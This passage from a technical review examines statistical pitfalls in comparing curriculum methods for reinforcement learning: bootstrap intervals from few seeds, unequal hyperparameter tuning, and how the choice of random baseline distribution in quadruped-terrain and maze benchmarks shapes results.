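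Gilewicz and colleagues trim in a third way, across runs pooled from all robots. For each robot, they first rescale the scores of individual runs so that the worst method's mean becomes 0 and the best method's becomes 1. Each curriculum then has 25 scores, five runs on each of five robots, and the IQM drops about six at each end. On random levels at difficulty 0.25, DR is the worst of the fourteen methods on Barkour, so its five Barkour runs are near 0 and probably make up most of the six scores dropped at the bottom. DR's overall score would then barely reflect its performance on Barkour, the robot on which it does worst.

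The rescaling also affects the result. The fourteen methods span 3.8 percentage points on Spot and 39.4 on Go1, so a one-point difference on Spot counts about as much as ten points on Go1. A method's rescaled score also depends on the other methods in the study. On W01-TEK, PAIRED+BiBC has the lowest mean, 70.3%, probably because of one collapsed run, and DR's 84.5% becomes 0.68. If the collapsed run had matched PAIRED+BiBC's other four, the lowest mean would have been 80.5%, from another PAIRED variant, and the same DR runs would have scored 0.37. Gilewicz and colleagues keep these totals in an appendix and base their advice on comparisons within each robot, which avoids the problem.

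### Why five runs give intervals that are too narrow

A bootstrap resamples only the observed runs. If none of the five runs collapsed, no resample will contain a collapse, and the interval will not reflect the risk of one.

Bootstrap intervals are too narrow even when the scores follow a normal distribution. Resampling treats the five runs as the whole population, so it underestimates the variance of the mean by a factor of (N − 1)/N, or 4/5. Unlike the t-distribution, it also makes no allowance for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from so few runs. For the five runs used earlier to compare error bars (0.52, 0.58, 0.60, 0.63 and 0.72), the t-based interval is 0.52 to 0.70. The bootstrap interval is 0.56 to 0.67, about 64% as wide.

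With three runs on one task, a 95% bootstrap interval is too narrow. Each resample has a 1/27 (3.7%) chance of containing the lowest run three times. This is more than the 2.5% cut off at the bottom, so the interval always starts at the lowest run and, by the same argument, ends at the highest. If the runs come from a symmetric distribution, all three fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

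Adding tasks helps because errors on different tasks partly cancel and the estimate of the spread improves. The table gives rough coverage for the mean, assuming normally distributed scores with the same spread on every task.

| Runs per task | One task | Five tasks | 26 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 75% | 86% | 88% |
| 5 | 85% | 90% | 92% |
| 10 | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| 30 | 94% | 94% | 95% |

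The five-task column corresponds to the quadruped totals, whose intervals are probably a little too narrow. A maze benchmark belongs in the first column, however many mazes it has, because the same trained agent attempts all of them, and an agent that turned out badly tends to do badly on many. On Atari and in the quadruped study, by contrast, each task has its own training runs.

Using mazes as strata would make matters worse, because resampling each maze separately mixes scores from good and bad agents, whose differences then cancel out as if the scores were independent. If runs vary as much in overall quality as they do in luck on a particular maze, the resulting interval for eight mazes is less than half as wide as it should be. Resampling whole runs fixes this by keeping each agent's scores together. Agarwal and colleagues also discuss resampling the tasks, which is appropriate for claims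 about untested mazes, but eight mazes in five families are a small sample to draw from.

### Published tests of the bootstrap

Agarwal and colleagues checked their intervals against large sets of extra Atari runs. Three runs per game gave intervals that were too narrow, while five to ten were adequate for a score aggregated over many games. For a single task, the bootstrap needed 20 to 30 runs. These findings agree reasonably well with the rough table above.

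Researchers had already warned against small samples in earlier work on single tasks. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer compared two algorithms with five seeds each. The bootstrap interval for the difference in return was 259 to 1,564, while Welch's t-test gave p = 0.031, which implies an interval starting at only about 100. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that in the same paper's tests on identical algorithms, the bootstrap found a difference about 10% of the time with fewer than ten runs, twice the nominal 5%. The Welch test's rate was closer to 5% but also exceeded it at small sample sizes. The follow-up, *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), reported very large error rates for the bootstrap unless samples exceeded about 40.

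Jordan and colleagues are more pessimistic about totals over many tasks. They ran each of eight algorithms about 334,000 times on each of fourteen small, classic environments to closely estimate the true scores. They then simulated 1,000 experiments at each of several sample sizes and counted an experiment as a failure if any algorithm's interval missed its true value. The failure rate fell to 5% only with between 10 and 100 seeds per algorithm-environment pair, depending on how they weighted the environments. Under the weighting where ten seeds were enough, the intervals were too wide to rank the algorithms. They advise against relying on the bootstrap for general benchmarks with fewer than 100 seeds.

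The two results conflict less than they seem to. Agarwal and colleagues asked whether one interval contains one true value, while Jordan and colleagues required all eight intervals to be right at once and used means of relative scores instead of IQMs. To allow for the many comparisons, Jordan and colleagues divided the 5% error rate by 112 (eight algorithms times fourteen environments). Each interval therefore ended near the second-lowest and second-highest of 10,000 resamples, and a bootstrap on few runs is least reliable in the extreme tails. This is a hard test, but a benchmark that ranks fourteen curricula has the same difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still prefers bootstrap intervals for totals across tasks and suggests a similar correction for multiple comparisons, which would need far more than five runs to work well.

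Patterson and colleagues also recommend the bootstrap as the default because it assumes little about the data, though they concede that it needs more runs to give tight intervals. They advise looking at the distribution first and using a t-based interval where its assumptions hold. This advice is sound for the 30 runs in their example, but five runs are too few to show whether the distribution is normal, and a t-based interval can also mislead when one run has collapsed. A UED paper with five runs can plot them all as dots, which takes no more space than an error bar and lets readers compute whichever summary they prefer.

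## Unequal tuning of the curricula and the baseline

Error bars and interquartile means describe a method's performance at one choice of hyperparameters, usually the best-scoring of many that the experimenter tried. A curriculum can therefore beat DR just because the experimenter searched longer for its hyperparameters, or ran DR with hyperparameters chosen for a curriculum.

### Separate tuning and frozen tuning

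Jiang and colleagues tuned each method in *minimax* separately. They varied PPO's learning rate (six values), its discount factor (three), λ, which controls how much PPO relies on its own predictions (three), and the entropy coefficient, which sets the bonus for varied actions (four). For the replay methods they also varied the replay rate, score function, ranking rule, staleness weight and temperature, and for ACCEL the number of edits. They ran each setting five times and kept the setting with the highest mean solve rate on three validation mazes after 30,000 PPO updates.

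The paper reports that the search covered subsets of these values, but not how many settings were tried for each method. The listed values give 216 combinations for DR, 15,552 for robust PLR and 46,656 for ACCEL. Running them all would have been impractical, since at five runs per setting and five hours per run, the full grid for robust PLR would take one GPU 44 years.

In JaxNav, Rutherford and colleagues instead tuned PPO's settings until DR performed well, fixed those settings for all methods, and then tuned only each curriculum's own settings. They ran every setting with three seeds.

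The PLR grid covered two replay rates, three buffer sizes and five options for choosing levels (one method with two temperatures and another with three cut-offs). That makes 2 × 3 × 5 = 30 combinations, or 90 runs at three runs each. The ACCEL grid added three numbers of edits, which brought the total to 270 runs. The SFL search changed one hyperparameter at a time and used 60 runs, whereas a full grid over its listed values would have taken 1,620 runs.

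### Whom each protocol favours

Keeping the settings fixed favours DR if the curricula would have done better with different ones, and the *minimax* search suggests that they would. The table lists the values Jiang and colleagues selected for four methods. The last column shows the single PPO set-up Coward and colleagues used for every method in *JaxUED*.

| PPO setting | DR | Robust PLR | ACCEL | Parallel ACCEL | All methods in JaxUED |
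| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discount factor | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Entropy coefficient | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The shared values in *JaxUED* are the ones that *minimax* found best for DR, so they probably give DR a small advantage.

The discount factors may differ because replay methods tend to train on mazes with longer routes to the goal, where the discount factor matters more. A reward 100 steps away counts for 61% of its value at 0.995 and 90% at 0.999. Some of the other differences may be noise. Parallel ACCEL differs from ACCEL mainly in playing new, replayed and edited levels at the same time, yet its tuned learning rate and entropy coefficient are different. With five runs per setting, chance can easily change which of two nearly equal settings scores higher.

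Tuning each method separately removes DR's advantage but can give the curricula one, because they have more settings to search. Readers can't judge whether this happened in *minimax* without knowing how many settings were tried.

A win counts for more when the protocol favours the loser. SFL beat DR on the worst levels of JaxNav with PPO settings chosen for DR. The car-racing experiment in the 2021 replay paper is similar. Jiang and colleagues searched a grid of 576 combinations of PPO and image settings using DR alone, then gave the PPO settings to the other methods, and robust PLR still beat DR on all 20 circuits. (Each trial lasted 300 PPO updates, about 12% of a full DR run, so the search may have favoured settings that learn quickly over those that end up best.)

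The same reasoning weakens a negative result in *No Regrets*. The older curricula failed to beat DR in multi-robot JaxNav, but they used PPO settings tuned for DR with a single robot. They might have done better with settings tuned for them.

Frozen settings may also handicap some curricula more than others. SFL, like DR, updates the agent on every training batch, so PPO settings chosen for DR may suit SFL better than robust PLR. Rutherford and colleagues didn't test this, and they list no separate search for the robust versions of PLR and ACCEL.

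To its credit, the study gave its own method, SFL, the shortest formal search. But the run counts, 60 against 270, may understate how much tuning SFL received. People who invent a method learn which values work while they develop it, and they seldom include those experiments in the count. They also choose the values to search, and they know the sensible range for their own method better than for other people's methods.

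### Validation mazes that count in the final score

The 2021 replay paper included its three tuning mazes in its eight-maze mean. *minimax* tuned on the same three mazes. It reports scores on the full 2021 benchmark, so its average almost certainly includes those mazes too, although it doesn't say so.

The 2021 hyperparameter search was also uneven. At most eight of the combinations that Jiang and colleagues list apply to DR (two entropy coefficients, two numbers of PPO epochs, and a network with or without a recurrent layer). PLR had another 24 combinations of its own settings.

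No agent trained on these mazes, so the overlap is milder than training on the test set. But the experimenter used scores on them to decide which agents to report. If a setting happens to suit spirals, the search is more likely to select it, and the same spiral then raises its final average.

Recomputing the 2021 averages without the tuning mazes shows whether this affected the ranking.

| Mazes | DR | PAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR | Robust PLR's lead over DR |
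| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three tuning mazes | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.27 |
| Other five | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| All eight | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

Robust PLR's lead hardly changes on the other five mazes. Three of them are variants of the tuning mazes, so they aren't a clean test, but the lead is still 0.20 on the remaining two, PerfectMaze and LargeCorridor. The overlap between tuning and test mazes is bad practice, but it probably did little harm to this comparison.

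PAIRED is the exception. It nearly matches DR on the tuning mazes but falls far behind on the other mazes. Most of the drop comes from SixteenRooms2, which may simply be a harder layout.

### The winner's curse

Suppose an experimenter tries 30 equally good settings with three runs each, and runs at the same setting have a standard deviation of 0.05. The mean of three runs then has a standard error of 0.05/√3 ≈ 0.029. Some settings will look better than others by chance, and the experimenter will pick the one with the best mean.

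The expected size of this error is

$$\text{excess} = m_K\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{r}},$$

where σ is the standard deviation between runs, r is the number of runs per setting, and m_K is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For 30 settings m_K is 2.04, so the winner looks 0.06 better than it is. For 90 settings m_K is 2.47, and the excess is 0.07.

| Runs per setting | Best of 10 | Best of 30 | Best of 90 |
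| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of settings. It differs by only about 0.01 between PLR's 30 settings in JaxNav and ACCEL's 90. The excess distorts a comparison much more when one method is tuned and another runs at a single default setting, because the default's score has no excess. Using few runs per setting also increases it. In XLand-Minigrid, Rutherford and colleagues searched with one seed. The listed values give 32 settings each for PLR and SFL, so neither had a larger grid, but a single run per setting is a noisy basis for choosing among them.

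These numbers assume that the settings are equally good and that luck is independent between them. If one setting is clearly better than the rest, the search will usually find it and the excess will be smaller. Using the same seeds for every setting may also reduce the excess, because the settings then share some of the luck.

### When fresh runs and fresh levels are enough

Retraining the chosen setting with only new seeds removes the luck of the tuning runs from its score. In the example, the expected score falls by 0.06 to its true value. If an experimenter tunes on seeds 0 to 2 and then reports seeds 0 to 9, three of the ten reported runs are lucky tuning runs, and 0.3 × 0.06 ≈ 0.02 of the excess remains. With five tuning runs among ten reported ones, as could have happened in *minimax*, half would remain. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Rutherford and colleagues say whether their final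 results include tuning runs.

Fresh runs don't correct a score that is inflated because the chosen setting particularly suits the validation mazes. Suppose 30 settings are equally good over all mazes, but each setting's true score varies from maze to maze with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard deviation of a three-maze average is then 0.058, so the best of the 30 will score about 0.12 higher on those three mazes than on mazes in general. This excess is a real property of the trained agents, so it will reappear with every new seed. Only scores on other levels remove it. If the three validation mazes are included in an average over eight, 3/8 of the excess remains, or about 0.04.

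The worst-case test in *No Regrets* does better here because it uses newly sampled levels, so settings can't have been fitted to individual test layouts. They could still have been fitted to that generator's levels as a whole. Rutherford and colleagues also don't name the score they used to choose settings, so it is unclear whether any method was tuned for worst-case or average performance.

An unequal search can also give one method a real advantage that persists on fresh runs and levels. Suppose two methods are equally good at a typical setting, and the true quality of each method's settings varies with a standard deviation of 0.05. With three runs per setting, the best of 5 is truly about 0.05 better than a typical setting, and the best of 90 about 0.11 better. The method with the longer search therefore leads by 0.06. Its agent is better, but the lead is not evidence of a better curriculum,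 since the other method would have gained just as much from 90 settings.

### The same methods in three codebases

DR's score varies considerably between implementations. Coward and colleagues compare their library's results with those of *minimax* and of dcd, the PyTorch code released with the 2021 replay paper. All results are mean solve rates on the *minimax* test mazes, with standard deviations over ten runs. In the third row, the agent uses S5, a newer kind of memory layer, instead of its usual recurrent layer.

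| Codebase | DR | PAIRED | PLR | Robust PLR | ACCEL | ACCEL's lead over DR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dcd | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.52 ± 0.13 | – | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.13 |
| minimax | 0.55 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.04 | – | 0.70 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 0.18 |
| minimax with S5 | 0.58 ± 0.05 | 0.58 ± 0.06 | – | 0.66 ± 0.04 | 0.72 ± 0.06 | 0.14 |
| JaxUED | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.61 ± 0.16 | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.66 ± 0.09 | 0.72 ± 0.05 | 0.03 |

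(Another version of the *minimax* paper gives 0.82 for robust PLR and 0.83 for ACCEL, the figures used earlier, with DR still at 0.55. ACCEL's lead in that version is 0.28.)

ACCEL scores about the same everywhere, while DR ranges from 0.55 to 0.69. DR's scores in *minimax* and *JaxUED* differ by 0.14, about six times the standard error of the difference, so seed noise doesn't explain the gap. Within *JaxUED*, no two of the four methods other than PAIRED differ by that much. A new curriculum that scored 0.68 would look much better than *minimax*'s DR but no better than *JaxUED*'s.

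Coward and colleagues call DR competitive with the leading methods, and their results support this. DR's average is slightly higher than robust PLR's, and ACCEL's lead over DR is 0.03, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.02 to 0.08. The interval doesn't rule out a modest real lead. The ACCEL runs in this table also used more environment steps than the DR runs.

DR catches up with the other methods in the table, but most of its gain must come from something other than the settings that *minimax* searched. DR has the same discount factor, λ, learning rate, entropy coefficient, rollout length, number of parallel simulators, PPO epochs and clip range in *JaxUED* as in *minimax*. The one visible difference is that *JaxUED* lowers the learning rate during training, which the *minimax* settings don't list.

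One candidate is how the replay code of *JaxUED* handles unfinished episodes. Each of the 32 simulator copies runs one maze for 256 steps. When the agent reaches the goal, it starts again in the same maze. After 256 steps, the program abandons the current attempt and assigns new mazes. An attempt lasts at most 250 steps, so the first one always finishes, but later ones often don't. An agent that needs 100 steps to reach the goal will finish two attempts and lose the third after 56 steps, before it earns any reward.

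In *JaxUED*'s DR, the agent gets a new maze after every attempt, and an unfinished attempt continues in the next batch, so it isn't lost. With 32 copies running 256 steps per update, an agent that needs 100 steps per maze gets through about 82 mazes per update instead of 32. Over 30,000 updates, that is about 2.5 million mazes instead of 1 million.

Coward and colleagues defend this as how reinforcement learning normally works and contrast it with earlier implementations, including *minimax*. DR doesn't score levels, so it gains nothing from repeated attempts at the same maze. If *minimax*'s DR did abandon episodes in this way, it was a weaker baseline than it needed to be. However, Coward and colleagues don't report DR with the older handling, so the size of the effect is unknown.

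Other differences could also contribute. The range of random mazes matters a lot, since DR in *JaxUED* drops to 0.54 when mazes have at most 25 walls. The libraries also differ in their software and probably in details that neither paper lists.

The replay methods did slightly worse without their own PPO settings, as expected. Robust PLR fell from 0.70 to 0.66 and ACCEL from 0.73 to 0.72. The drop for robust PLR has a standard error of 0.03, so it could be due to chance.

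An experiment to isolate the effect of tuning would train DR, robust PLR and ACCEL in a single codebase, first with the PPO settings that *minimax* chose for DR and then with those it chose for ACCEL, keeping everything else the same. At the 1 to 1.5 hours per run reported for *JaxUED*, ten runs of each combination would take about 70 GPU-hours. Repeating the DR runs with the older handling of unfinished episodes would add about 30 GPU-hours.

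### Fairer searches

The simplest remedy is to give every method the same search budget. Equal numbers of settings, runs or GPU-hours can favour different methods, but equal runs would be a reasonable default where runs take similar time. DR would use its whole budget to tune PPO, while ACCEL would have to divide the same budget between PPO and its own settings. This disadvantage to ACCEL is fair, because anyone who adopts it will also have to tune the extra settings.

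Equal tuning budgets are now practical. Rutherford and colleagues report that a run in single-robot JaxNav takes 42 minutes with PLR or ACCEL and 46 with SFL. If tuning runs took as long, tuning used about 46 GPU-hours for SFL, 63 for PLR and 190 for ACCEL. Giving SFL and PLR the same 270 runs as ACCEL would have added about 285 GPU-hours, or a day and a half on their eight-GPU server. In 2021, when a single PLR run took about 100 hours, a 270-run search would have taken 27,000 hours.

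A single budget still hides how much of a method's score depends on the search. A paper can show this by reporting the expected score as a function of the number of settings tried. Suppose the experimenter has tested K random settings and sorted them from worst to best by validation score, and t₍ᵢ₎ is the score of the i-th on fresh runs and fresh levels. If someone drew k of these settings at random, with replacement, and kept the one with the best validation score, the expected result would be

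$$S(k) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} t_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{K}\right)^{k} - \left(\frac{i-1}{K}\right)^{k}\right].$$

The bracket is the probability that the i-th setting is the best of the k drawn.

For example, method A might score 0.60, 0.62, 0.64, 0.66 and 0.68 across its five settings, while method B might score 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.80 across its five.

| Settings tried | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
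| 1 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

A is the better choice for someone who can try only one setting, and B for someone who can try three or more. A paper that reports only the best setting would give 0.80 for B and 0.68 for A, and omit that B usually does worse without tuning. Five settings are too few for a smooth curve, but a 30-setting search would be enough for a useful one. The extra compute goes to fresh runs, which every setting needs, not only the best one.

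The third option is to use the same settings across several tasks. This suits UED well, since the field's main claim is that agents cope with levels nobody prepared them for. A method that needs new settings for each environment is harder to use where the designer can't test the result. An experimenter could choose settings on three environments and report scores on a fourth, then rotate which environment is held out.

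This would work poorly for settings that have no natural common scale. A buffer of 1,000 levels may be large in one environment and tiny in XLand-Minigrid, which has three million rulesets. The experimenter can express such settings relative to the task, for example as a share of the levels sampled, but that choice can itself favour one method. The value chosen for a common setting also matters, as the shared PPO values in *JaxUED* show.

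Rutherford and colleagues say that one set of default values for SFL works well across domains, but their main results use different values in each. In JaxNav they shrank the buffer from 1,000 levels to 100 and drew every training level from it instead of half. In Minigrid they sampled 25,000 levels instead of 5,000 each time they rebuilt the buffer, and rebuilt it half as often. In their ablations, on three seeds, the smaller buffer helped in JaxNav and made no significant difference in Minigrid. A good first test would be to run SFL at its defaults in all four domains, against rivals that also keep one setting throughout. This would show how much of its lead remains without separate tuning for each domain.

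## What the random baseline samples from

A domain randomisation (DR) agent trains on whatever levels its generator draws. Coward and colleagues point out that the formal model behind UED describes the possible levels but defines no true distribution over them. The experimenter has to choose one, so DR is a family of baselines, one for each distribution. The choice of baseline can determine the result of a comparison with a UED method.

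Drawing every parameter uniformly can produce a very lopsided set of levels. In the quadruped benchmark, five of the eight terrain parameters set how strong a feature is (roughness, slope, stair height, gap width and block height). At difficulty 0.25, all five are in the lowest quarter of their ranges. A uniform draw meets that condition with probability (1/4)⁵, or about once in 1,024 draws. A full DR run on Go1 draws about 104,000 terrains, so only about 100 of them are as gentle as those in the headline test. Gilewicz and colleagues call that test in-distribution, although a DR agent almost never trains on such terrain.

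The parameter ranges were set on one robot, W01-TEK, so that uniformly sampled terrain would be neither trivial nor mostly impossible, and were then scaled to body size for the other robots. This gives a reasonable baseline on W01-TEK but a very harsh one on the other three. After training, domain randomization (DR) passes 36.0% of full-range terrains on W01-TEK, 3.9% on Go1, 1.5% on Go2 and 1.0% on Barkour.

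### ACCEL's easy start

ACCEL and DR differ in two ways in this benchmark. ACCEL chooses which levels to replay and edit, and it begins with easy levels because its generator shrinks every uniform terrain to difficulty 0.1. DR draws from the full range throughout. If ACCEL outperforms DR, either difference could be the reason.

The ACCEL pseudocode in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* takes a level generator as an input and fills part of the buffer from it before training begins, but doesn't require the generator to produce easy levels. The paper still presents an easy start as part of the method, since its abstract describes curricula that "start simple but become increasingly complex".

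*JaxUED* appears to run ACCEL without an easy start. The same routine draws new random mazes for PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL, and the listed settings include no easier generator for ACCEL. In *JaxUED*, ACCEL scores 0.72, the same as plain PLR, and DR scores 0.69. One would expect these scores if the easy start produced much of ACCEL's advantage elsewhere, but they are weak evidence because the codebases also differ in other ways.

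On the quadrupeds, ACCEL probably trains on fairly gentle terrain for a long time, perhaps for much of the run. It scores edited terrains in only about 70 of the roughly 400 iterations on Go1, so no terrain can be more than about 70 edits away from an easy one. Over 70 edits of two parameters each, a given parameter changes about 17 times. Without selection, it would typically drift by about a quarter of its range, though selection could push it further.

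### What the controls show

To separate the two explanations, an experimenter needs levels drawn uniformly from the full range and easy levels, each with and without selection. DR samples the full range without selection, and robust PLR adds selection. DR-easy samples easy levels without selection, using the same generator as ACCEL. The benchmark doesn't run robust PLR on easy levels, so ACCEL has to serve as the fourth condition, although it also edits levels. DR-mixed is another control, which shrinks each terrain to a random difficulty between 0 and 1.

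The table gives success rates in percent, first on random terrain at difficulty 0.25 and then on the held-out structured suite.

| Method | Training terrain | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR | Full range | 84.5 / 52.5 | 34.9 / 30.2 | 20.0 / 20.4 | 20.9 / 22.3 | 14.9 / 9.9 |
| DR-easy | Difficulty 0.1 | 90.2 / 55.4 | 61.6 / 38.6 | 33.2 / 23.8 | 59.5 / 28.3 | 14.1 / 8.0 |
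| DR-mixed | Random difficulty | 89.9 / 58.5 | 61.2 / 42.5 | 25.9 / 27.4 | 36.4 / 34.2 | 16.2 / 11.8 |
| Robust PLR | Selected from full range | 86.9 / 55.1 | 45.9 / 38.3 | 23.7 / 24.1 | 33.5 / 37.0 | 14.3 / 10.2 |
| ACCEL | Easy, then selected and edited | 90.5 / 57.5 | 53.7 / 45.1 | 27.8 / 33.4 | 54.7 / 38.3 | 17.4 / 17.1 |
| Terrain-CL | Difficulty follows success | 87.7 / 58.9 | 62.3 / 45.8 | 34.1 / 27.7 | 60.1 / 42.8 | 16.5 / 11.9 |

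Easier training terrain is enough to explain ACCEL's whole lead over DR on Go1's random terrain. ACCEL beats DR by 18.8 points on this test, but DR-easy, which has no scores and no buffer, beats DR by 26.7 points and ACCEL by 7.9 (p ≈ 0.02 by a Welch test). DR-mixed does about as well as DR-easy. If only ACCEL and DR had been run, readers would probably have credited the lead to ACCEL's selection of levels.

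The results differ on Go1's structured suite, where ACCEL leads DR by 14.9 points and DR-mixed closes 12.3 of them. The remaining 2.6-point gap has a 95% interval of about 0 to 5.2, so five seeds are too few to tell whether ACCEL is better than DR-mixed on Go1. ACCEL leads DR-easy by 6.5 points, which is clearly more than seed noise. The benefit credited to selection therefore depends on which random baseline ACCEL is compared with.

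ACCEL does better against DR-mixed on some of the other robots, leading on the suite by 6.0 points on Go2, 4.1 on Barkour and 5.3 on Spot, but it trails by 1.0 on W01-TEK. Seed noise doesn't explain the leads on Go2 and Spot. On Spot, DR-easy is slightly worse than DR on both tests, so an easy start can't explain ACCEL's lead there.

Robust PLR gives the clearest evidence that selection helps, since it draws from the same terrain as DR. On the suite, it beats DR by 8.1 points with Go1 and 14.7 with Barkour. SFL (here, robust PLR scored by learnability) reaches 45.2% on Barkour's suite, 22.9 points above DR, while easy terrain without selection gains only 6.0. On Barkour's random terrain, easy terrain helps more than SFL's selection, gaining 38.6 points compared with 10.2.

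Selection may also make training easier. SFL, for example, tends to avoid terrain that the robot always fails. When most of the full range is too hard, the useful levels are mostly the easier ones. On W01-TEK, where DR performs reasonably well on the full range, robust PLR gains only 2.4 points on random terrain and 2.6 on the suite, and neither gain is significant. Finding a suitable difficulty automatically is a real benefit of a curriculum, but a well-chosen fixed distribution might provide much of it.

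ACCEL's edits also complicate the comparison. Shrinking a uniform terrain weakens all its features in proportion, whereas repeatedly editing two parameters can leave one strong feature on nearly flat ground, which is the kind of terrain that makes up the structured suite. ACCEL may therefore do well on the suite because of its edits, even if choosing terrains by score contributes little. A control that made the same edits but kept terrains at random would test this.

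### Does the test at difficulty 0.25 favour easy training?

DR-easy trains at difficulty 0.1, close to the headline test's 0.25, so its score on that test may simply reflect practice on similar terrain. The next table gives ACCEL's lead over DR-easy in percentage points on each kind of test. It omits Spot's full-difficulty result because all of Spot's scores there are close to zero.

| Test | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
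| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random terrain, difficulty 0.25 | +0.3 | −7.9 | −5.4 | −4.8 | +3.3 |
| Random terrain, difficulty 0.5 | +1.6 | −7.5 | +1.2 | +4.1 | +3.2 |
| Random terrain, full difficulty | +1.7 | +2.8 | +2.1 | +1.6 | – |
| Held-out suite | +2.1 | +6.5 | +9.6 | +10.0 | +9.1 |

DR-easy beats ACCEL on Go1, Go2 and Barkour at difficulty 0.25 but trails it on all three at full difficulty and on the suite. Several of these gaps are small enough to be noise, particularly at full difficulty, where success is rare, but the pattern suggests that the headline test overstates DR-easy's performance relative to ACCEL. It also overstates DR-easy's performance relative to DR-mixed. On Barkour, DR-easy leads DR-mixed by 23.1 points at difficulty 0.25 and by 5.9 at difficulty 0.5, but trails it by 5.9 on the suite.

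The test setting doesn't explain DR's poor results, though. At full difficulty, the test terrain comes from DR's training distribution, yet DR is still in no robot's top group. On Go1, it passes 3.9% of these terrains, while DR-easy, which never trained above difficulty 0.1, passes 13.2%.

DR's agents have learned to walk on flat ground, where they succeed in 65.7% of episodes on Go1 and 90.9% on Barkour, only a few points below DR-easy. They seem to lack practice on mildly uneven ground. Every robot starts on a flat disc and restarts there after a fall, so a robot that falls as soon as it leaves the disc practices almost entirely on flat ground. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the scores.

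### Terrain-CL, a curriculum without regret

Terrain-CL, the hand-designed curriculum, splits the simulated robots into 256 groups of 32. Each group trains on one uniformly drawn terrain for the whole run. The terrain has eleven strength levels, from flat to full, and each group starts at a random strength between 0 and 0.5. A group moves up one level when it succeeds and moves down when its robots travel less than half as far as their commands require. A group that passes the highest level moves to a random level.

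This rule has no regret estimate, level buffer or edits, yet it is in 13 of the 20 top groups that Gilewicz and colleagues report, more than any other method. ACCEL is in 11, DR-mixed in 7, DR-easy in 4, and DR and robust PLR in none. Terrain-CL is in all four top groups on Go1 and Barkour but in none on Spot. These counts are only a rough guide because membership in a top group also depends on how much a method's runs vary.

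Terrain-CL and DR-mixed shrink uniform terrain in the same way, so comparing them roughly measures the benefit of adapting the difficulty. On random terrain at difficulty 0.25, Terrain-CL is ahead by 23.7 points on Barkour and 8.2 on Go2, but behind by 2.2 on W01-TEK. On the suite, it is ahead by 8.6 points on Barkour, 3.3 on Go1, and less than half a point on each of the other robots. Adapting the difficulty therefore helps a lot on Barkour and makes little difference on W01-TEK or Spot.

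Terrain-CL also shows that DR's problem is not a lack of variety. Terrain-CL can use at most 2,560 non-flat terrains in an entire run (256 terrains at ten strengths). DR draws about 40 times as many on Go1 and does much worse.

### Mazes with 25 and 60 walls

The main choice in defining a random distribution of mazes is how many walls the generator may place. Coward and colleagues vary this limit, training agents on mazes of up to 60 or up to 25 walls and testing them on the same held-out set. The limit applies to the random mazes used by DR and both versions of PLR. For PAIRED, it caps the number of editing steps the learned generator may take.

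The table gives mean solve rates with standard deviations over ten seeds. The last three columns are Welch comparisons with DR at 25 walls, calculated from the rounded scores.

| Method | Up to 60 walls | Up to 25 walls | DR's lead at 25 walls (95% interval) | t | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DR | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.54 ± 0.12 | – | – | – |
| PLR | 0.72 ± 0.08 | 0.47 ± 0.11 | 0.07 (−0.04 to 0.18) | 1.4 | 0.19 |
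| Robust PLR | 0.66 ± 0.09 | 0.46 ± 0.09 | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.18) | 1.7 | 0.11 |
| PAIRED | 0.61 ± 0.16 | 0.17 ± 0.16 | 0.37 (0.24 to 0.50) | 5.9 | < 0.001 |

DR's score falls by 0.15 when the wall limit drops from 60 to 25. At 60 walls, the largest gap between any two of DR, PLR, robust PLR and ACCEL is 0.06. The choice of random mazes therefore matters more in this benchmark than the choice among these four methods. Training on sparse mazes may give worse results because several test mazes, such as the perfect mazes, are dense.

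The paper says that DR "significantly" outperforms every other UED method at 25 walls, but it reports no significance test. The claim holds for PAIRED. The evidence doesn't support it for either version of PLR, and the paper's table has no 25-wall result for ACCEL. DR may well be better than PLR here, but detecting a true gap of 0.07 with this much variation would take about 43 runs per method, and the experiment used ten.

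PLR is slightly ahead of DR at 60 walls and slightly behind at 25, so the wall limit could also appear to reverse the ranking. That reversal is uncertain too, because the gap between the methods changes by 0.10 with a standard error of 0.06.

The wall limit alone doesn't determine how DR and robust PLR rank. In the 2021 replay paper, which also used 25 walls, robust PLR averaged 0.63 over eight test mazes, while DR averaged 0.38. In *JaxUED*, DR is nominally ahead of robust PLR at the same limit. The codebases differ in how they run DR and in their test sets, so these results don't show which difference accounts for the change in ranking.

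Rutherford and colleagues found that the methods converge on mazes with at most 30 walls, but they changed only the test mazes, and their agents still trained on mazes with up to 60 walls. Their conclusion that DR is competitive where there are few obstacles therefore does not show how DR would do if it trained on sparse mazes. Coward and colleagues vary only the training mazes, so neither study covers all four combinations of sparse and dense mazes for training and testing.

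### Choosing a fair distribution

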